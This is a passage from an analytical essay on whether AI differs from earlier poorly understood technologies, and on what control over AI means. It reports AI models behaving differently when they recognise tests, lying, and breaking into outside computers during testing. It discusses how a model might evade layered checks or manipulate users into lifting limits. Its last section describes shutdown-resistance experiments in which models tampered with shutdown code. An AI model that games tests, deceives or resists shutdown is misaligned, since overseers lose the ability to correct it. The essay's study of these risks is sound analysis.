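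Researchers have tried to make models treat tests as real. Højmark's group planted beliefs through training, partly because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. When the group stated the preferences in the instructions, GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal signals until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This is promising, but testers need access to the model's internals and must find the right signal, which brings back the interpretability problems that testing from outside was supposed to avoid. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to know that it was being evaluated.

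## Whether earlier technologies were understood before they were used

Many earlier inventors did not know how their inventions worked, which counts against Amodei's claim that developers' ignorance of their own models is "essentially unprecedented". Engineers drained mines with steam engines, doctors prescribed aspirin and farmers bred cattle long before anyone could fully explain the results. These cases refute the strict version of premise 3, but the inventors were ignorant of different things, and only some were in the position of an AI developer.

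### Steam, ether, pills and pigs

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Newcomen could follow each of these steps, so he understood the mechanism. He lacked the principle, the general law that relates heat to work. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the core of it in 1824, 112 years later, and physicists needed until about 1850 to get it right, because Carnot still thought of heat as an indestructible fluid. In modern form the law is

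greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 kelvins) and condenses it at 40 °C (313 kelvins) can turn at most 1 − 313/373, or 16 per cent, of the heat into work. Newcomen's engines managed about half of one per cent and James Watt's about 3. Watt's generation measured how much water an engine lifted per bushel of coal and raised that figure by experiment, but nobody could tell a mine owner how much improvement was still possible.

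Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The German company Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane found that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. In the 72 years between, doctors could predict well what a tablet would do for a headache, but they were less able to predict its other effects. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so aspirin can make the stomach bleed. Aspirin also blocks a related substance that helps blood clot, so small regular doses can prevent some heart attacks.

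The mechanism of general anaesthesia has taken longer still. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston, and surgeons in London were using it about two months later. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. Anaesthetists measure potency by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts. For nitrous oxide this is about 104 per cent of normal air pressure, and for halothane, a much stronger gas, 0.75 per cent. Their solubilities in oil are about 1.4 and 224, so

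nitrous oxide: 1.04 × 1.4 ≈ 1.5

halothane: 0.0075 × 224 ≈ 1.7

The potencies differ by a factor of nearly 140, yet the products are almost the same. This rule predicted potency very well but misled researchers about the mechanism. For decades they thought anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, until Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed in 1984 that anaesthetics could act directly on a protein with no fat present. Researchers now know many of the proteins involved, but 180 years after Morton they still disagree about how acting on these proteins causes unconsciousness.

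Selective breeding is the oldest of these technologies and the most like training an AI model. A breeder chooses which animals will have offspring, much as a developer chooses which answers to reward, and neither designs the inner workings that result. Farmers bred animals this way for about ten thousand years, guided only by the observation that offspring resemble their parents. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900.

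Breeders usually got the traits they selected for, but sometimes other traits came with them. In the twentieth century, pig breeders selected for lean, muscular animals and spread a genetic defect that made some of them die suddenly under stress, such as on the way to slaughter. From the 1970s, breeders could identify these pigs by having them breathe halothane, which made their muscles go rigid. Junichi Fujii and colleagues did not trace the defect to a single mutation until 1991, so breeders had a working test years before they knew the mechanism. They could trust the test partly because the piglets did not know they were being tested.

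In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that not knowing why something works is common in medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilize patients' moods for over half a century without knowing for certain why it works. London contrasts this with structural engineering, where an expert can justify each decision using well-tested causal models. Medical theories are often less reliable than the treatments they are meant to explain. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory about how the disease recurs, and they stopped only when clinical trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most have some theory behind them.

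London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is poor, and that hospitals should not reject an accurate AI system merely because it is opaque. But he would limit each system to the tasks on which trials have shown it to be reliable. This restriction suits a program that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that people ask about health, marriage and taxes.

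### Answers first, explanations later

In *Intellectual Debt*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019) named this pattern "intellectual debt", which people incur when they accept answers that work without finding out why they work. In a later chapter of the same title, he quotes the leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil, which states that its mechanism is unknown. In his view, aspirin remained unexplained until 1995, when researchers showed how the drug fits into the enzyme it blocks. Vane had already identified the chemical process that aspirin interferes with, so the date depends on how detailed an explanation must be to count as understanding.

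Zittrain does not think all such debt is bad, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. He worries that AI extends the drug industry's method of discovery to a seemingly unlimited number of fields. Without a theory, people also cannot predict where their answers will fail. He describes how students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with full confidence. They then painted a plastic turtle so that the classifier labeled it a rifle from every angle.

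Debts also interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two copies of an ordinary book about flies on Amazon, one for $1.7 million and the other for $2.1 million. One seller's program always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other program charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27

and about ten more rounds brought the dearer copy to $23.7 million. Both rules were simple and sensible, and anyone who saw them together could have predicted the result. With opaque systems nobody can read the rules, so testers have to try the combinations. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, but more than a million possible combinations if three or more can interact at once.

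Zittrain's evidence counts against calling the use of AI without understanding it "unprecedented", since people used modafinil and aspirin before they knew how the drugs worked. It supports the weaker claim that AI is increasing this kind of ignorance faster than before. He also gives a reason to doubt that explanations will follow, as they did for aspirin. The companies with the most data may be content with answers, while the academics who would look for explanations have neither the data nor the models.

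### Good theory and bad surprises

Nuclear physics looks like a better example for premise 3. Witt (2025), in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, points out that physicists concluded within months of the discovery of fission that it could be used to build a bomb, whereas AI experts still disagree about which risks are real. Yet the bomb designers sometimes made large mistakes despite their theory.

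On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times as much. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, about 40 per cent lithium-6 and 60 per cent lithium-7. The designers relied on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily:

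lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium

They expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. In the flood of fast neutrons, however, it produced tritium as well:

lithium-7 + neutron → helium + tritium + neutron

This reaction releases a neutron for each one it absorbs. The extra tritium led to more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

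The designers understood the principle and nearly all of the mechanism, but their prediction was still badly wrong. They soon found the mistake because they had calculated the yield from a list of reactions that they could recheck. AI developers have no comparable list to check when a model behaves unexpectedly.

Engineers can also know every part of a machine and still be surprised by how the parts interact. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems are complex, meaning that a fault in one part can affect others in ways operators do not expect and cannot see. Some are tightly coupled, meaning that events follow one another too quickly for operators to stop and think. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident however careful its operators are, which is why he called such accidents normal.

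His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. Another instrument made it seem that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They did not stop the leak for more than two hours. The core was badly damaged by then, and about half of it melted.

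Each of these faults was understandable on its own, and the valve that stuck was itself a safety device. Perrow concluded that adding safety devices can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. His critics answer that this accident was avoidable. The same type of valve had stuck open in 1977 at a plant in Ohio. The operators there worked out what was wrong in about twenty minutes, but nobody passed the warning on effectively. Other researchers have found that some organisations, such as those that run aircraft carriers, operate complex and tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. Perrow was probably too fatalistic, but he was right that knowing a system's parts is not enough to understand the whole system.

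Large conventional software has the same problem. The core of the Linux operating system has about 40 million lines of code. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take almost four years, and programmers would have changed much of it by then. In 2012, as Zittrain recounts, a routine update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments, and the bank needed days to work out what had gone wrong. It was able to do so because people had written the code for reasons that other people could reconstruct. In this respect, even very tangled software is easier to understand than an AI model's weights.

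### What might still be new

Lack of understanding alone therefore does not set AI apart. Amodei's second argument is about what a poorly understood system might do. He thinks that training could make a model able to deceive people and inclined to seek power, and that this could never happen with ordinary software. Drugs and steam engines do not deceive anyone either. Animals, markets and institutions are stronger candidates for precedents.

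AI models can be used for many purposes, as can electricity, computers and money, whereas regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This generality matters mainly because no trial can cover everything people might ask a model to do, which removes the safeguard that London relies on.

A model that works as an agent also chooses its own means. So do a sheepdog working out its route around the flock and a company's staff finding ways to meet a sales target that the directors never imagined. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, classes AI with markets and bureaucracies as a social technology. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) quotes his view that such systems "both depend on and go beyond the knowledge and decisions of individual people". This describes prices well, which nobody sets as a whole and which can all go wrong together. In the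 flash crash of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe more than a trillion dollars off American share prices for 36 minutes. But the comparison with AI is limited, because a market has no aim of its own and a bureaucracy is made up of people who can be asked what they are doing.

Resistance to correction also has precedents. A bull may charge the farmer who tries to pen it, and ministries and companies often outlast people who try to reform them. In an interview quoted by Prospect magazine, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts that AI will soon surpass people, says of current models, "We're catching our AIs lying", though nobody had instructed them to lie or meant to train them to. People have long lied to their employers, and societies use audits, courts and informers to deal with it. Those methods work partly because dishonest employees get tired, fall out with one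 another and fear prison, and nobody knows how well they would work on AI models.

The most troublesome difference may be that developers keep replacing the AI models that researchers are trying to explain. The aspirin that Vane studied in 1971 was the drug Bayer had sold in 1899, so three generations of chemists had worked on the same molecule. The best diagrams of an AI model's reasoning describe a 2024 model that its developer has since replaced several times. Markets and institutions also change while people study them, and economists have never had the kind of certainty about them that chemists have about aspirin. Interpretability researchers can reuse their methods on a new model, but they have to check again whether their earlier findings hold.

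AI has spread quickly before being explained, and this is the only part of its situation that is clearly not new. The use of ether as an anesthetic spread across the Atlantic in two months, and how it works is still not fully explained.

Each of these features therefore existed somewhere before AI. Institutions come closest to having them all, but they are made of people, and people understand one another fairly well from their own experience. A weaker version of premise 3 still holds. AI is the first manufactured product that is so general, chooses its own means, might resist correction and comes out in new versions before anyone has explained the old ones.

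### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think history is a better guide to AI than this list suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform society, because people must turn inventions into products and then change how they work. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines.

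Narayanan and Kapoor add that the difficulty of understanding how AI works slows its adoption for dangerous uses. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as judging the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complicated models are harder to test. One program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the facts it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

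*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, says that a normal technology can still be unpredictable, and that powerful technologies such as cars and social media typically have social effects that nobody foresees. Some readers think this stretches the word "normal" too far. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* objects that the systems Narayanan and Kapoor foresee would be close to artificial general intelligence, which it does not consider normal. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing that wish.

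The journalist Derek Thompson made a stronger objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), which asked whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's answer, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he accepts their view that AI affects jobs slowly but considers its dangers abnormal, because they emerge without even the developers knowing of them. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the early internet also brought new dangers. Worms spread from computer to computer, and fifteen-year-olds could take leading websites offline. People coped by finding and fixing flaws, without restricting access to computers, though Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while. This shows that societies can adapt to dangers they did not foresee, but it is less relevant to dangers that come from the tool's own behaviour,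 since people wrote those worms to spread.

For people who think agency sets AI apart from earlier technologies, the main point is that AI can act before anyone puts it to use. A dynamo does nothing until somebody connects it to a factory. The normal-technology thesis is based on that delay, and holds that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the models that broke into outside computers in 2026 did so during testing, before any customer had adopted them. The Castle Bravo bomb test also caused harm before deployment, though the bomb did not choose its target. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) himself expects the thesis to hold unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves its own design. His historical argument is strong on how slowly people change their habits and workplaces, but weaker on agents, because none of the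 technologies he draws on could act without being told how.

The table compares what people understood about five technologies while using them. The last column gives the action that would have stopped the harm.

| Technology | Principle | Mechanism | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective breeding, before 1900 | Only that offspring resemble parents | No | Rough | Stop breeding from affected animals |
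| Steam engine, 1712 | No law of heat and work until 1824–1850 | Mostly | From measurements of existing engines | Shut the engine down |
| Aspirin, 1899 | In outline | No, until 1971 | Good for pain, poor for side effects | Stop taking it |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1954 | Yes | Mostly, with one reaction overlooked | Too low by a factor of 2.5 | Stop testing |
| AI models, 2026 | Yes, the training procedure | Selected pieces | Good for average error, poor for aims | A halt, if everyone kept to it; no proven way to make them safe in use |

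## What control is, and whether it needs understanding

Whether people are losing control of AI depends on what control is, and those who warn about the loss seldom define it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of the subject can lack a definition. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

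Achieving a goal also doesn't count as control if the outcome was inevitable or came about by luck. A person who wants the sun to rise gets this wish every day without controlling the sun, and a lottery winner doesn't control the lottery. Unlike most definitions, this one doesn't require control *over* anything. Chin and colleagues mention a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. By the same reasoning, people could lose control because of AI even if no AI gained it, for instance if courts received so much fake evidence that judges could no longer settle cases.

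### Four requirements

Anyone in control must be able to set goals and change them. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport may lose the holiday by insisting on the original flight instead of booking a later one. A government cannot set goals on an issue that has deadlocked its parliament.

Achieving a goal takes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which repeats because the world keeps changing. The loop can fail at any stage. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and the pilots lost control. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had recognized that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but managers decided to launch. A truck driver whose brakes fail can see the queue ahead and rightly decide to stop, but cannot.

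The loop also needs enough variety, meaning enough different responses to handle whatever its surroundings produce. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will fail in any weather, however powerful the boiler. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, since a powerful heater set never to run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a weak one.

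Finally, the goals of the people and machines that do parts of the work must be compatible with the overall goal. A delivery company needn't care if a driver wants to learn the guitar, but it must care if the driver wants to steal parcels. If it pays a bonus for each parcel scanned at the right address, the driver can scan the parcels and keep them, which is reward hacking by a human. This requirement often conflicts with the need for variety, because a driver with more freedom can solve more problems on the road but also has more ways to work against the company.

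The thieving driver has control and the company has lost it, so asking whether there is control makes little sense without saying who has it and over which goals. The sinking of the Titanic shows how much the answer depends on which goal we consider. The ship could float with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened at least five. Had it opened only four, the crew would have lost control of the compartments but not of the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, they would have lost the ship but probably not the passengers. Some survivors lost their belongings and arrived late, but still achieved their larger goal of reaching America alive.

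Loss of control in this sense is common and much older than AI, as Chin and colleagues accept. It happens when people miss trains and when governments lose elections. The definition is therefore useful for finding out what has gone wrong, but a loss of control is a reason for alarm only if someone shows that it is serious and hard to reverse.

### Systems that escape, and people who lose influence

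Official definitions focus on the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as when general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and be in a setting that let them do so.

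The European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses a less demanding definition, under which the loss of control could be temporary. It describes the risk as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, and covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, notes that even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails would technically count under the bill.

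Someone who says that people are losing control of AI may therefore be stating the obvious or predicting a catastrophe. To prevent this confusion, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A report of a deviation is weak evidence that a strict loss is coming, although both are called loss of control.

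Loss of control can also be passive, when people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the AI isn't resisting it. For example, after a Starbucks promotion in South Korea caused outrage in May 2026, it emerged that some of the seven people in the approval process had signed off without opening the attachments.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of passive loss to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to give people what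 they want.

This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI systems decide faster. The company that gained the business could then lobby for laws that suited it, so people would lose influence in politics as well as in the economy. In the milder result, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would live comfortably, perhaps on government payments, but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford necessities such as land and energy, because AI systems would outbid them. Redistribution might prevent poverty, but people would still rely on a state that no longer needed them.

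Their best evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to citizens because they need less tax from them. There are exceptions to this pattern. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can outlast a government's need for taxpayers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, which is that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while human influence declines. If disruption along the way slowed AI development, the process might stop halfway.

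In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no AI system has escaped, so humans would still have control under the official definitions. But people could no longer set the goals that shape their future, which counts as losing control under the definition that Chin and colleagues prefer. Making AI models obey their developers would reduce the risk of escape but would not prevent this other loss of control, and might even speed it up, because obedient systems are easier to put in charge of things.

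### The climate and an AI agent compared

The four requirements let us compare control of the climate with control of an AI agent a company has deployed.

| Requirement | Climate | Deployed AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | Nearly 200 governments have to agree | One company can change the instructions in minutes |
| Sensing | Good for emissions, carbon dioxide and temperature | Good for recorded actions, poor for aims |
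| Deciding | Divided among governments, companies and households | Quick for a company, but slow compared with the agent |
| Intervening | Takes decades to show in the temperature | Fast for instructions and access, slower for retraining |
| Variety of response | Many known ways to cut emissions | Probably too few for everything a general agent might do |
| Aligned parts | Many countries and companies profit from fossil fuels | The agent may pursue aims nobody intended |

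In the climate control loop, measurement works well but decision-making breaks down. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has no defined seat of authority. Humanity can still complete a loop, as it did with the ozone layer. Scientists discovered that industrial gases were thinning the layer, governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer began to recover. But far more of the economy depends on fossil fuels than ever depended on those gases.

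The slow response makes deciding harder. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If it cut this by a tenth tomorrow and held it there, the IPCC's figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives

4.2 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.002 °C of warming avoided per year

The planet would take about 50 years to become 0.1 °C cooler than it would otherwise have been, and a single El Niño can change the temperature by more than that. A government that judged its climate policy by temperature would conclude that the policy had failed. Governments can judge such a policy by emissions instead, but only because scientists have worked out how emissions affect temperature.

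With an AI agent, one company can decide alone, and the main weakness is in sensing. The company can record everything the agent does, but the agent's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour, and it may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Agents can also act faster than people can check. If an agent takes one action per second and a person needs 30 seconds to check each action, the person can check about 3 per cent of what one agent does, or 0.03 per cent of what a hundred agents do. Another AI model could check the rest, but somebody would then have to check whether that model is reliable. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

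This contrast holds for one company controlling its own agent. If the goal is to control what all AI developers do, the decision-makers are also divided, though there are far fewer of them.

### How many responses are enough

In 1956, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby put the need for variety into numbers with his law of requisite variety. Suppose that 100 different disturbances can upset a system, that its controller has 10 responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Since the 10 responses have to cover 100 disturbances, at least one of them must serve for 10 or more, and those lead to at least 10 different outcomes. In general,

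number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

and here 100 / 10 = 10. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs at least 100 responses. If 10 outcomes are acceptable, as when any temperature between 19 and 25 °C will do, then 10 responses may be enough, provided that they are the right ones.

The law shows why limiting access is an attractive safeguard. If a company restricts an agent so that it can go wrong in only 20 ways instead of 100, the minimum number of outcomes with the same 10 responses falls to 2. However, the agent can then do less useful work. The law has an exception for responses that lead to the same outcome whatever the disturbance, such as shutting a machine down, provided the shutdown works.

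Poor sensing reduces variety as well. A controller with 100 responses will use at most 10 of them if its instruments can distinguish only 10 kinds of disturbance, because it cannot detect when the others are needed. Developers could have a remedy for every fault in an AI model and still fail to control it if several faults looked the same from outside. No one can list all the disturbances that a general-purpose agent might cause, so we cannot use the law to calculate how many safeguards the agent needs. But the law suggests that a few fixed rules will not be enough for an agent with wide access.

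### Must a good regulator be a model?

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later seemed to prove that control requires understanding. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". Chin and colleagues rely on this theorem when they say that a decision-maker needs a good model of its surroundings.

What the theorem proves is narrower. A regulator responds to the states of a system, and each combination of state and response leads to an outcome. Conant and Ashby measured success by how little the outcomes vary, using entropy:

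entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all outcomes)

where p is the probability of each outcome. A room that is always at 20 °C has an entropy of 0. If it is at 20 °C half the time and at 15 °C the other half, the entropy is 1, and if the split is 90 to 10 it is about 0.47. Uneven odds mean lower entropy and, on this measure, better regulation.

In any given state, all the responses that the best possible regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If it sometimes turned the heater on in a cold room and sometimes left it off, with different outcomes, then using one response more often could make the odds more uneven and lower the entropy, so it would not be the best possible regulator. Its designer can therefore keep exactly one response for each state and drop the rest. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

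This is much less than most people mean by a model. A thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm follows such a rule, but it contains no information about how heat moves through walls. The measure of success is also odd, because a heater that kept the room at a constant 50 °C would score perfectly.

Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that other regulators can do equally well without being models, although these are more complicated than they need to be. They also acknowledged that their proof assumes the frequencies of the system's states stay the same or change slowly. If the frequencies change, the regulator needs a new model. This is difficult for AI because developers replace the system every few months.

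Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) go further in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, concluding that the original paper does not strictly prove the claim in its title, even on its own terms. They add that researchers have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, for instance, described a small vehicle with a light sensor on each side, each wired to the opposite wheel. Light from the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle steers towards a lamp without any map of the room. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on whether AI models contain models of the world, describes the theorem's premises as "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

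Virgo and colleagues offer a repaired version of the theorem. They call a regulator good if, from some starting point, it can keep itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator. The repaired theorem covers more cases than the original but gives even less support to the idea that controllers must understand what they control.

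Neither theorem shows that developers must understand an AI model's mechanism to control it. At most, a controller needs to respond suitably to each situation, and predictive understanding can be enough for that.

Another part of the 1970 paper makes a better case for understanding. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to the error's cause. A cow's body produces more heat after its blood cools, but it can also produce heat before the blood cools, because nerves in the skin detect cold air. Regulation that responds only to errors can never remove them completely.

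People can cut emissions to prevent future warming because they understand what causes it. AI developers mostly correct bad behaviour after it appears in tests or in use, by training the model to stop. This works well for faults that are frequent, visible and small, but not for a fault whose first appearance is a disaster. Amodei has the stronger argument about such faults, because developers would have to recognise the cause inside the model before it had any visible effect.

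### Horses, employees and markets

People control many things without understanding their inner workings. They rode horses for thousands of years before anyone knew how a muscle contracts. A rider knows what a horse will do when the reins tighten and what is likely to frighten it. Chin and colleagues mention a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company that steers its drivers with routes, rules and bonuses. Central banks raise interest rates to slow inflation, although nobody can trace the effect through every household and firm.

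Watson and Brezovec deny that this is control. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that people have control in any sense worth having if they observe a system and shape its conditions so that it reliably produces the result they want. This seems right, though reliability is a high standard for inflation policy to meet.

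Narayanan and Kapoor apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They would rely on audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. They also expect companies to have a commercial reason to keep control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

Safety engineers have long worked in a similar way. In the method that Barrett and colleagues use, engineers define limits that a whole system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and then ask how each part of the control loop could let the system breach them. The method can reveal dangers even when every component works as intended. Barrett and colleagues leave aside whether an AI model's aims match those of its developers, and consider it an open question whether the method would work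 for AI as capable as people.

Stix and colleagues recommend external limits on AI systems because researchers understand so little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. These limits would restrict where a system may work, what tools it gets and what it may do with them, and would give it only the permissions its task requires. They argue that people would need such limits even if researchers solved alignment, since a system with good aims can still malfunction.

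All these methods work best against something that does not anticipate them. A blizzard doesn't wait for the night when the boiler is broken. If safeguards cover 95 of 100 possible failures and failures happen at random, one in twenty gets through. But an opponent that can find the gaps will choose one of the other five every time. Layers of safeguards have the same weakness. Three independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of bad actions will together miss

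0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

An AI model that had learned how the checks work might pick an action that all three miss, and the multiplication would no longer apply.

The theory of control offers little help with this problem. Conant and Ashby call the regulated system the regulator's opponent, but their opponent never changes its behaviour in response to the regulator. Chin and colleagues leave for further work situations in which others react strategically.

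People can usually control horses and employees even when they resist. But a horse cannot study its rider's habits, and an employee is seldom much smarter than everyone who checks their work. An AI model that was capable enough to understand its overseers and inclined to resist them would be harder to control. How closely current models fit this description is an empirical question, and some have already got around restrictions during tests.

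Such resistance would weaken some safeguards more than others. Audits depend on seeing what a model is really doing, so deception can defeat them. A limit on access works whatever the model's aims, as long as the model cannot get round it or have it lifted. Stix and colleagues worry that advanced systems might get such limits lifted by manipulating poorly informed users into giving them more tools and permissions.

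Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a capable model can do little damage until people give it power, which they can decline to do. The main threat to this defence may come from people rather than the model. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, companies that tightly restrict their AI systems will lose business to those that do not, so each will have a reason to give its systems a little more authority than is safe.

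## The evidence that control over AI is declining

Premise 4 holds that people's control over AI is weak and getting weaker. It could be getting weaker because AI agents go wrong in a larger share of their tasks, because their failures do more damage, or because people are slower to notice and correct them. Most of the published figures are counts of incidents, which also depend on how much work agents do:

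reported incidents = number of tasks × failures per task × share of failures that somebody reports

If people gave agents ten times as many tasks and the agents failed half as often per task, people would have five times as many failures to deal with, even though each agent would be more reliable.

### Disobedience in the laboratory

Laboratory tests can measure failures per task, because researchers know how many times they ran each test. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, tested whether models would let people switch them off. A model worked through some simple maths problems and then received a warning that its computer would shut down if the model asked for another. It could prevent this by tampering with the shutdown program. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the program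 in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to accept the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, had confused the model. When they added that the shutdown took priority, o3 complied every time. Schlatter's group then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, with many wordings. Several models still resisted some of the time despite explicit instructions, and in one version a model resisted in 97 per cent of runs. Models were more likely to resist when the order to allow a shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message, although the developer's instructions should carry more weight.

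Models therefore don't always obey a plain order to stop, which matters for control whatever the reason. But the results depend so much on wording that they are weak evidence about whether newer models are more obedient than older ones.

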